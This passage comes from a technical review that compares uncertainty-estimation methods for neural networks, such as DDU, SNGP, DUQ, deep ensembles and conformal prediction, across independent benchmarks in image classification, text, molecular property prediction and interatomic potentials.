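On CIFAR-10, DDU matched the ensemble with a single pass. On near-OOD images, its lead over the softmax was many times larger than the variation between runs, but on far-OOD images the lead was less than twice the softmax network's variation. On ImageNet, DDU scored almost 0.1 below the softmax on near-OOD images, probably because ImageNet has too few images per class to estimate DDU's covariance matrices well. The Laplace approximation trailed the softmax on CIFAR-10 but matched the ensemble on ImageNet.

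Of the methods in the table, only the ensemble and temperature scaling beat the ordinary network in every column. Temperature scaling's small leads on CIFAR-10 are within the variation between runs. Even so, none of the more elaborate single-model methods improved on the ordinary network as reliably.

Mucsányi and colleagues also found DDU weak on ImageNet, in a different test. Their unfamiliar inputs were mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs, on which accuracy fell by 27%. DDU had the lowest AUROC of all methods, 0.675. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance had the highest, but it was the only method trained on examples of these corruptions, and it no longer led when the corruption was one step stronger.

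### Why the early gains shrank

The table compares each method's lead over an ordinary softmax network in its inventors' experiments with its lead in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues. Values are differences in AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The inventors' far-OOD figures cover SVHN alone, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Inventors, far | Benchmark, far | Inventors, near | Benchmark, near |
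|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | +0.021 | −0.010 | not tested | −0.015 |
| SNGP (2022) | +0.014 | −0.028 | +0.009 | −0.025 |
| DDU | +0.035 | +0.023 | +0.019 | +0.027 |

DDU kept its lead, while DUQ and SNGP lost theirs. Some of DUQ's early success came from an easy pair of datasets, clothing images and handwritten digits, where it beat the ensemble by almost 0.1. Some also came from the weak softmax baseline in the DUQ paper, and a gain of 0.02 disappears when the baseline improves by more than that.

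Tuning explains another part of the difference in results. Postels and colleagues chose each method's settings by the loss on held-out images. For DUQ, this rule selected a gradient penalty of zero, which switches off its protection against feature collapse. This is unsurprising, because the held-out images come from the training distribution, where the penalty slightly lowers accuracy. Their DUQ reached only 0.843 on SVHN, close to the 0.861 that its inventors measured without the penalty. Tuning on OOD images would avoid this, but would use information that a real user may not have.

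This dilemma affects every method that trades accuracy for caution on unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues avoided it by fixing DUQ's penalty at 0.5, but DUQ still did worse than the softmax, so tuning is only part of the explanation.

DDU also did badly in the 2022 study. Its AUROC on SVHN was 0.663, with a spread of 0.073 between runs, against 0.979 in the original paper. The large 2026 benchmark measured 0.935 on a broader set of far-OOD images. The two higher results agree fairly well, so the low one probably reflects the weaker classifier or the way Postels' group implemented DDU. Their ensemble also scored unusually low, at 0.758 on CIFAR-100 images, compared with about 0.9 elsewhere.

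Small changes in how one computes uncertainty can matter more than the choice of method. The usual epistemic score of an ensemble is the mutual information, which is based on entropy. Hofman and colleagues replaced entropy with the expected error of the most likely class, which makes the epistemic term exactly zero whenever all members choose the same class. The ensemble's AUROC on CIFAR-100 images fell from 0.901 to 0.799, far below that of the ordinary network.

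The benchmark's choice of uncertainty score may have hurt SNGP's results. The benchmark draws 100 sets of logits from SNGP's Gaussian process layer and uses their mutual information to detect OOD inputs. Liu and colleagues instead ranked images by the size of the logits in 2020 and by the largest softmax probability in 2022. Both of their scores respond directly when the mean logits shrink towards zero far from the data, which is probably SNGP's strongest signal. Mutual information depends mainly on the spread between the samples, and the variance that creates this spread cannot grow much in SNGP.

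### Does fine-tuning handicap SNGP?

Both ImageNet benchmarks started from conventionally pretrained weights, which could be unfair to SNGP. Spectral normalisation is meant to shape the features throughout training, and a network that has already discarded information about its inputs may not recover it in a short period of fine-tuning. Bounding the weights after training can also damage the classifier. Hofman and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 epochs, and SNGP's area under the accuracy-rejection curve on ImageNet was 0.892, well below the ordinary network's 0.927. This gap is consistent with such damage.

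The objection has some force for ImageNet, but it cannot explain the results on CIFAR-10. There the same team trained SNGP from scratch for 200 epochs, and it still did worse than the softmax on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Pretraining is also not always an obstacle, since Liu and colleagues got their strongest result, on chatbot requests, by fine-tuning a pretrained BERT.

Fine-tuning also puts the ensemble at a disadvantage. Its members normally start from different random weights, but on ImageNet all ten started from the same pretrained weights and differed only because of randomness in fine-tuning. The ensemble still beat the softmax. A fair test of the defence would train SNGP and its competitors from scratch on ImageNet and compare their OOD detection, which Liu and colleagues did not measure on that dataset.

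### Does more distance awareness give better uncertainty?

If these methods work because they preserve distances, a stronger constraint should improve their uncertainty estimates, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this by training small networks on handwritten digits with many regularisation strengths. They rotated the test digits by 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20 and computed the rAULC over all angles.

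For DUQ, the rank correlation between penalty strength and rAULC was −0.83, so a stronger penalty went with a worse ranking of mistakes. The correlation was weaker for DDU (−0.43) and SNGP (0.61), but it was 0.96 for MIR. Instead of constraining distances, MIR adds a second network that reconstructs the input from the features, which forces the features to retain information about the input. Stronger reconstruction also helped OOD detection, while the distance constraints showed no clear relation to performance.

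They suggest that the constraints fail because they rely on the ordinary distance between pixel values, which means little for images. Another possible explanation is that residual networks preserve coarse distances even without the constraints, as Smith and colleagues found.

Two things weaken the experiment as evidence. The network had three fully connected layers of 100 units, and its description mentions no residual connections. Without them, spectral normalisation cannot prevent feature collapse, so in theory it should not help. Postels had also helped to invent the only method that showed a clear benefit. Still, the image benchmarks agree with the experiment's results. SNGP and DUQ, the methods that depend most on distance awareness in their output layers, did worse at OOD detection than a plain softmax.

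### Can any method separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

Mucsányi and colleagues applied the entropy decomposition to 12 methods that produce several predictions or a distribution over them, including SNGP, evidential classifiers and ensembles. For each method, they computed the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic parts over real images. The correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet and was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods on CIFAR-10. An active learner that chose the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty would therefore pick nearly the same ones as a learner that chose the most ambiguous images.

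Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones and the models therefore have higher epistemic uncertainty about them. The paper estimates the size of this effect with ImageNet-ReaL, in which several people labelled each image. The spread of the human labels measures ambiguity independently of any model. Its correlation with the models' epistemic uncertainty, computed with a different decomposition, was at most 0.45. The much higher values above therefore come mainly from the methods.

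No method predicted the human disagreement well. Almost all had rank correlations with it between 0.37 and 0.46, while the Mahalanobis detector's was near zero. This could be useful, because the detector's score for an image correlated only 0.15 with the ordinary network's uncertainty, so the two together come much closer to separate measures than any decomposition did. DDU also pairs a distance or density with a softmax, but its detection on ImageNet was poor, so this approach still lacks a distance score that works at that scale without examples of the shift.

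### Choosing which images to label

Active learning is a more direct test of how useful the estimates are. Hofman and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, added 1,000 in each of nine rounds and retrained a ResNet-18 each time. They scored each method by its average accuracy over the rounds. Their simple baseline was margin sampling, which picks the images where an ordinary network's two largest class probabilities are closest.

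| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, random images | 0.794 |
| Ordinary network, margin sampling | 0.815 |
| SNGP | 0.739 |
| DDU, feature density | 0.814 |
| DUQ | 0.824 |
| Variational Bayesian last layer, epistemic score | 0.824 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.843 |

DUQ did well here, although it failed on the pool of mostly ambiguous digits in the DDU paper. CIFAR-10 contains few ambiguous images, so a score that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty is less likely to go wrong.

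The ensemble led mostly because it was a more accurate classifier, not because it chose better images. Even with randomly chosen images, it matched the ordinary network with margin sampling.

The single-model methods did much worse on numerical data. One task was to recognise 26 letters from measurements of their shape. The ordinary network averaged 0.934 with random examples and 0.959 with margin sampling, while DUQ averaged 0.202 and SNGP no more than 0.286. With scores this low, the DUQ and SNGP networks had probably failed to train, perhaps because the benchmark fixed their settings in advance. On the other numerical dataset, even the ensemble did worse than random selection. It averaged 0.783 when it chose examples by epistemic uncertainty and 0.857 by total uncertainty, against 0.875 for an ordinary network with random examples. Hofman and colleagues suggest that examples near a class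 boundary are informative to label and have high aleatoric uncertainty.

### Tests on text

Text classifiers matter for this comparison because SNGP got its best results with one. *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) tested a range of methods on English, Danish and Finnish, and varied the amount of training data to imitate languages with few resources. The methods included BERT models with SNGP's output layer, BERT models with DDU's density score, and ensembles of LSTMs, an older type of network.

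Pretrained models and ensembles gave the best results overall. The comparison does not put SNGP or DDU directly against an ensemble of BERT models, so the advantage of pretraining is hard to separate from that of the uncertainty method. More training data sometimes made the uncertainty estimates worse, the opposite of what one would expect if they mainly measured lack of knowledge. The analysis of individual sentences suggests that this happened because total uncertainty followed noise in the data much more than the model's lack of knowledge. This agrees with the strong correlations between the two kinds of uncertainty on images.

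### Would one larger network do as well?

Ensembles are more accurate than their members, and this higher accuracy by itself improves several of the measures. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compares ensembles with single, larger networks of similar accuracy and concludes that a larger network can reproduce an ensemble's benefits. Disagreement among the members did not contribute meaningfully to OOD detection, and performance on shifted data followed from performance on ordinary data.

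Abe and colleagues' claim conflicts with the usual explanation of why ensembles work. It also seems to conflict with Ovadia and colleagues, who doubled the filters of a single network and saw no improvement on moderately or strongly corrupted images. The claim covers only models that are equally accurate on ordinary images, so both findings can be true if doubling the filters did not raise that accuracy as much as an ensemble does.

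Doubling the number of filters in every layer roughly quadruples a network's weights and the computation per prediction, because a layer's weight count is proportional to the product of its input and output channels. The wider network therefore needs about as much computation as an ensemble of four of the original networks, but it is simpler to train and deploy because there is only one model to train and store.

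The single-pass methods are still faster. On CIFAR-10, Postels and colleagues measured prediction times of 0.36 milliseconds per image for an ordinary network, 0.44 for SNGP and 0.49 for DDU, against 5.17 for ten passes of dropout. Training took about twice as long as for an ordinary network with SNGP or DDU, and about three times as long with DUQ. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, a single model took about 3 hours to train on ImageNet and the ensemble-based methods about 25. They recommend deep ensembles to users who need good results on every task, and DDU to those who lack the compute for one. Their results support recommending DDU on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, DDU detected near-OOD images much worse than the ordinary network did, so a user with similar data would do better with temperature scaling or a Laplace approximation.

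## Independent comparisons in regression

Regression has no built-in uncertainty baseline like the softmax, because an ordinary network outputs only its prediction. The nearest equivalent is a mean-variance network, whose extra output can reduce accuracy. The software library described in *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) includes a small benchmark on housing prices and concrete strength. On one of the two datasets, a plain network did better than the networks that estimate a whole distribution.

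Errors in regression also vary in size. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but a house valuation can be off by 1% or 50%, and a buyer wants to know which to expect. The uncertainty estimate should therefore be in the units of the target, giving an interval such as €300,000 ± €20,000. With labelled test data, evaluators can check how often such intervals contain the true value.

### Ranking errors and getting their size right

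Rank correlation compares the order of the uncertainty scores with the order of the absolute errors. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Even an ideal estimate stays below 1, because an uncertain prediction can have a small error by chance.

Interval coverage is the share of test examples whose true value lies inside the predicted interval. A 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. If the errors are Gaussian, the 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations on each side of the prediction.

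The miscalibration area extends this check to intervals of every width. For each width, one plots the share of errors expected inside the interval under a Gaussian (68% within one standard deviation, 95% within two) against the share observed. The area between this curve and the diagonal is 0 for perfect calibration and 0.5 at worst.

Suppose a model makes five predictions with absolute errors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and gives them standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The rank correlation between the errors and the standard deviations is 1. But every error is ten standard deviations, so no 90% interval contains its true value and the miscalibration area is about 0.5. Multiplying all the standard deviations by ten fixes the scale and leaves the rank correlation at 1. As with ECE, a model can also have good coverage without ranking its predictions, since a model that gives every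 input the same interval can still have 90% coverage.

### Predicting the properties of molecules

Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, compared methods on five datasets of small molecules. Four are public and cover solubility, solvation energy, lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat) and atomization energy. The fifth is synthetic. A simple formula computes its target from the molecule's structure, so the target has no noise. The main model was a message-passing network, which treats a molecule as a graph and exchanges information between neighbouring atoms.

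They tested several kinds of ensemble, most with 16 members, as well as Monte Carlo dropout and mean-variance networks. They also used the average distance to the eight nearest training molecules as an uncertainty score, and fitted a Gaussian process or a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to the network's features. These last two methods need only one neural network, but fitting them used a fifth of the data. They ran every method on eight random splits of the data and on one scaffold split, which puts molecules with rarer core structures in the test set.

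No method ranked errors well on every dataset. The mean-variance network had a rank correlation of about 0.65 on the synthetic data and about 0.1 on lipophilicity. Its most certain quarter of predictions had a typical error 75% below the overall figure on the synthetic data, but a larger error than the test set as a whole on lipophilicity. The lipophilicity measurements are noisy and cover a narrow range, which makes the errors hard for any method to rank.

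The methods differed more clearly in the scale of their uncertainty estimates. The ensemble consistently underestimated its errors, while the random forest and the Gaussian process beat nearly all the ensemble methods on miscalibration area and negative log-likelihood. On the scaffold split of the synthetic data, six methods had miscalibration areas several times larger than on any random split, but the random forest and the Gaussian process avoided such large increases. Hirschfeld and colleagues recommend the random forest on learned features as a reasonable first choice.

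This result favours single-network methods, but the ensemble was at a disadvantage because its variance included only the disagreement among its members. In the version by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, each member also predicts a noise variance, which would have widened the intervals on the four datasets with measured or computed properties.

### Simulating atoms

The most detailed test of single-network methods in regression concerns neural interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. The gradient of the energy gives the force on each atom. Chemists use these forces to simulate how a material moves, with a small fraction of the computation that quantum-mechanical calculations require. If the network predicts a wrong force for an unfamiliar arrangement, atoms may collide or fly apart, making the simulation useless.

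*Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (Tan, Urata et al., 2023) compared four methods on the same network architecture: an ensemble, a mean-variance network, deep evidential regression and a Gaussian mixture. The ensemble had five members, or four on the largest dataset. The Gaussian mixture method fits several Gaussians to the 128-dimensional features of an ordinary trained network, so it is DDU's density score without class labels or spectral normalisation. All uncertainties were for the forces, and the training labels came from quantum calculations, which have practically no noise.

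The three datasets get progressively harder. The first, rMD17, contains ten small organic molecules. The training and test structures for each molecule come from the same simulation, so the test requires only interpolation. The second contains shapes of the ammonia molecule. Training and validation used 78 shapes with energies of up to 5 kcal/mol, and the test used 129 shapes with energies of up to 70 kcal/mol. The table shows results on these two datasets. Here, AUROC measures how well the uncertainty separates large errors from small ones, and force errors are averages in kcal/mol per ångström.

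| Method | AUROC, rMD17 | Ammonia force error, first training | Stable ammonia simulations, first training | Ammonia force error, after two rounds of new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.801 | 48.0 | 50% | 6.2 |
| Mean-variance network | 0.819 | 53.6 | 25% | 10.8 |
| Evidential regression | 0.854 | 53.3 | 42% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.766 | 50.2 | 33% | 8.4 |

On rMD17, evidential regression ranked errors best, beating the ensemble on nine of the ten molecules. It led on every uncertainty measure except miscalibration area. Its uncertainties covered eight orders of magnitude because training pushed the outputs $v$, $a-1$ and $b$ towards zero. The epistemic variance is $b/(v(a-1))$, so if all three are 0.01 it is 100, and lowering $v$ to 0.001 raises it to 1,000. The uncertainties therefore ranked errors well but had the wrong scale, which fits the finding by Meinert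 and colleagues that the loss does not determine $v$. In some molecules the outputs depended mainly on the type of atom, and Tan and colleagues found that this pattern was unrelated to the errors. The ensemble predicted the forces most accurately, and the mean-variance network least accurately.

The ranking changed on ammonia, where the test shapes lay far outside the training range. The ensemble and the Gaussian mixture beat the other two methods on every uncertainty measure. The mean-variance network came last, as one would expect, since its loss does not constrain the variance far from the training data.

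Tan and colleagues then used each method to choose new training data. Starting from a known structure, they moved the atoms step by step in the direction that most increased the uncertainty, with a term that kept the structure physically plausible. They computed the correct forces for the new structures, added 20 structures in each of two rounds and retrained. The share of stable simulations rose by 52 percentage points for the Gaussian mixture and by roughly 30 to 40 for the other three methods. After retraining, only the ensemble predicted the correct energy barrier for ammonia's inversion, in which the nitrogen atom passes through the plane of the three hydrogens.

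The third dataset consists of silica glass structures with 699 atoms each. The networks trained on 1,318 structures from mild conditions, and the 373 test structures came from hotter or more rapidly deformed glass. All four methods ranked the errors fairly well, and which was best depended on the measure. The methods differed more in simulations. After 100 new structures were added to the training data, the ensemble's simulations stayed stable for much longer than before, and the Gaussian mixture's improved less. The mean-variance network's simulations never stayed stable for more than one picosecond, and those of evidential regression did not improve. After a second round of new structures, the ensemble's and the mixture's simulations became unstable sooner than after the first, although both methods' errors on the test set had fallen.

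Tan and colleagues conclude that single networks cannot yet consistently match ensembles for this purpose. The ensemble needed about five times the training time and memory of one network. Part of the ensemble's lead in the simulations probably comes from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates, since each method's own network supplied the forces and averaging five networks makes them more accurate. The experiment does not separate the two effects, but one could do so by letting each method choose the new data and then training the same kind of network on every selection.

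### Tuning every method separately

A method can also do badly in a comparison because its settings do not suit the data. Wimer, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials*, searched for the best settings of each method separately and screened 16,250 networks. They compared an ensemble of the ten best plain networks with Monte Carlo dropout, a mean-variance network, a Bayesian network and a mixture density network, which predicts a weighted combination of several Gaussians. The Bayesian network and dropout used ten passes per input, and the mean-variance and mixture density networks used one.

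For the energies of six elements, the ensemble usually had one of the lowest calibration errors. For the forces, a single network matched or beat the ensemble on every element except nickel. The mixture density network was best on copper and molybdenum, the mean-variance network on lithium and silicon, and the Bayesian network on germanium. Dropout was the worst on average. After tuning, the best single network was on average more accurate than the combined prediction of the ten best, contrary to the usual result.

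The mean-variance network may have done better partly because Wimer and colleagues added a squared-error term for the energy to its loss. This term stops the network from lowering the loss by inflating the variance instead of improving the prediction. It may also have helped that the test data were a random tenth of the same collection, since Tan and colleagues had found that mean-variance networks rank errors well on familiar data. Wimer and colleagues conclude that single-pass methods can compete with ensembles where data are plentiful but tend to overestimate errors where data are sparse.

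Their calibration error is the root mean square difference between the predicted standard deviation and the actual absolute error. It is also lower for more accurate models. If errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the model correctly predicts 1 every time, the calibration error is about 0.64. A model with errors half as large and equally correct uncertainty gets 0.32. Small differences between methods on this measure are therefore weak evidence of differences in the quality of their uncertainty estimates.

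### What recalibration can repair

Many of these scores have the wrong scale, and some, such as distances and densities, have no natural scale at all. A set of held-out labelled examples can fix this. For an uncertainty score $U(x)$, Hirschfeld and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both computed a variance

$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = a\,U(x) + b$$

and chose $a$ and $b$ to give the lowest negative log-likelihood on the held-out examples. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, a distance of 2 becomes a variance of 1.1. This adjustment suits evidential regression, whose scale is arbitrary, and after it evidential regression had the best likelihood on rMD17.

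The adjustment cannot add information to the score. A positive $a$ keeps the inputs in the same order, so the rank correlation does not change. If the score is unrelated to the errors, the best fit has $a$ near zero and every input gets nearly the same variance, as happened for many methods in the molecular tests. In those tests, recalibration lowered the worst negative log-likelihoods almost tenfold, but it harmed some methods that had been well calibrated, because the fit depended heavily on which examples were held out.

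Conformal prediction calibrates intervals. Its simplest form computes the absolute error on each held-out example and uses a high quantile of these errors as the half-width of every interval. With 99 held-out examples, the 90th smallest error is the half-width of a 90% interval, so if that error is 3.2, every prediction gets an interval of ±3.2. These intervals are guaranteed to contain the true value at least 90% of the time on average, even if the network predicts poorly. The guarantee assumes that held-out and new examples are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same source in no particular order.

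These intervals all have the same width, but conformal prediction can also start from intervals that a model supplies. For each held-out example, the procedure measures how far the true value lies outside the model's interval, counting the distance as negative if the value lies inside. For an interval from 4 to 8, a true value of 9 gives 1 and a true value of 5 gives −1. If the 90% quantile of these numbers is 0.5, the procedure widens every interval by 0.5 at each end, so the interval from 4 to 8 becomes 3.5 to 8.5.

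The coverage guarantee applies to the average over all inputs and may not hold within a particular group. For example, if 90% of a hospital's patients are easy to predict and 10% are hard, intervals that contain the true value for every easy patient and no hard patient have 90% coverage overall.

Held-out data from the same source as the training data also contain no information about unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) illustrates this on a one-dimensional problem by comparing a Gaussian process, a conformal network, a Bayesian network and an ensemble trained with a term that pushes its members apart. All four gave similar uncertainty bands within the training range and visibly different ones beyond it. The conformal intervals take their shape from the underlying network, so they widen outside the training range only if the network's own intervals do.

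### Calibrated intervals on images from a new source

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, measured how much coverage prediction intervals lose when test images come from a different source than the training images. They trained a 34-layer ResNet to predict a number from small images, on 12 datasets with about 6,600 to 20,600 training images each. They compared five ways of producing a prediction interval for each image: conformal prediction, quantile regression, a mean-variance network, an ensemble of five plain networks, and an ensemble of five mean-variance networks. Before testing, they used the conformal procedure to adjust all intervals to give exactly 90% coverage on held-out images from the training source.

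| Task | Difference between training and test images | Coverage of the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Counting cells (synthetic) | none | about 90% for all five methods |
| Counting cells (synthetic) | 50 to 150 cells in training, 1 to 200 in testing | 59% for the mean-variance ensemble |
| Wealth of a region, from satellite images | different African countries | 82–89% |
| Size of a brain tumour | different scans from the same collection | 82–89% |
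| Volume of a heart chamber | contracted hearts in training, filled hearts in testing | 60–80% |
| Size of a skin lesion | Austrian images in training, Australian in testing | at most 82% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | different hospitals | 55–70% for most methods |
| Area of buildings, from the air | two American cities in training, rural Austria in testing | at most 81% |

Gustafsson and colleagues compared five methods, all of which were well calibrated when there was no shift between training and test data. Under the shifts in six real-world tasks, none reached 90% coverage on any task. On synthetic images, coverage fell with each increase in the shift. Averaged over the real-world tasks, the two ensembles had the smallest coverage errors, the most accurate predictions and the narrowest intervals, but even the better ensemble's intervals were too narrow to rely on.

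They then let the model abstain on inputs that looked unfamiliar. They fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to the network's features, much as in DDU, and rejected any image whose density under this mixture was lower than that of 95% of the held-out images. The mean-variance network's intervals applied only to the remaining images.

On the synthetic images, this worked well. For cell counts outside the training range, the model rejected about 46% of the images and coverage rose from 54% to 89%. On the real images, the gains were small. For heart volumes, the model rejected 29% of the images and coverage rose only from 73% to 75%, so many of the images on which the intervals failed must have had ordinary-looking features. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better density model, but they cannot fully explain the gap between synthetic and real data.

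The density score still did better than rejecting images with a high predicted variance. On the synthetic data, it also gave better coverage than a simpler density measure, the average distance to the ten nearest training images. Spectral normalisation brought no significant improvement, which agrees with most of the ablations on classifiers. An ensemble of five networks, each with its own density model, had the lowest average coverage error of all the abstaining methods but rejected the most images, and among these methods every improvement in coverage came with more rejected images.

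### Methods without independent regression tests

Independent groups have seriously tested deep evidential regression and feature density, but not most of the other single-model methods. DUQ has no regression version. No independent regression benchmark appears to include SNGP or depth uncertainty networks. The evidence for depth uncertainty networks comes from their inventors' tests on tabular datasets and flight records, and the evidence for SNGP is mainly one-dimensional illustrations.

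The DEUP paper contains the one independent test of DUE, whose uncertainty estimates tracked prediction errors on drug combinations less well than an ensemble's did. DEUP itself did poorly in the benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues.

Recent comparisons do not test the newer single-pass methods on regression. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) covers six approaches to regression, including deep ensembles, dropout, conformal prediction and a mean-variance baseline, but none of the newer methods. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025), which proposes a new method, compares it with DUE and SNGP on image classification but not on regression, although its regression test would suit them. That test splits each of several small tabular datasets into two clusters and uses mostly one of them for training, so the test examples lie some distance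 from the training data.

The review *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* reports that chemistry researchers still have no standard benchmark for uncertainty and no consensus on which methods are reliable. It describes a study in which Tran and colleagues predicted how strongly small molecules bind to metal surfaces. The most effective of the methods they tested was a Gaussian process on features from a convolutional network. A Gaussian process on learned features also did well in the molecular tests by Hirschfeld and colleagues. Both results support this approach, which SNGP and DUE share, but neither study tests the distance constraints that SNGP and DUE add to the network below the Gaussian process.
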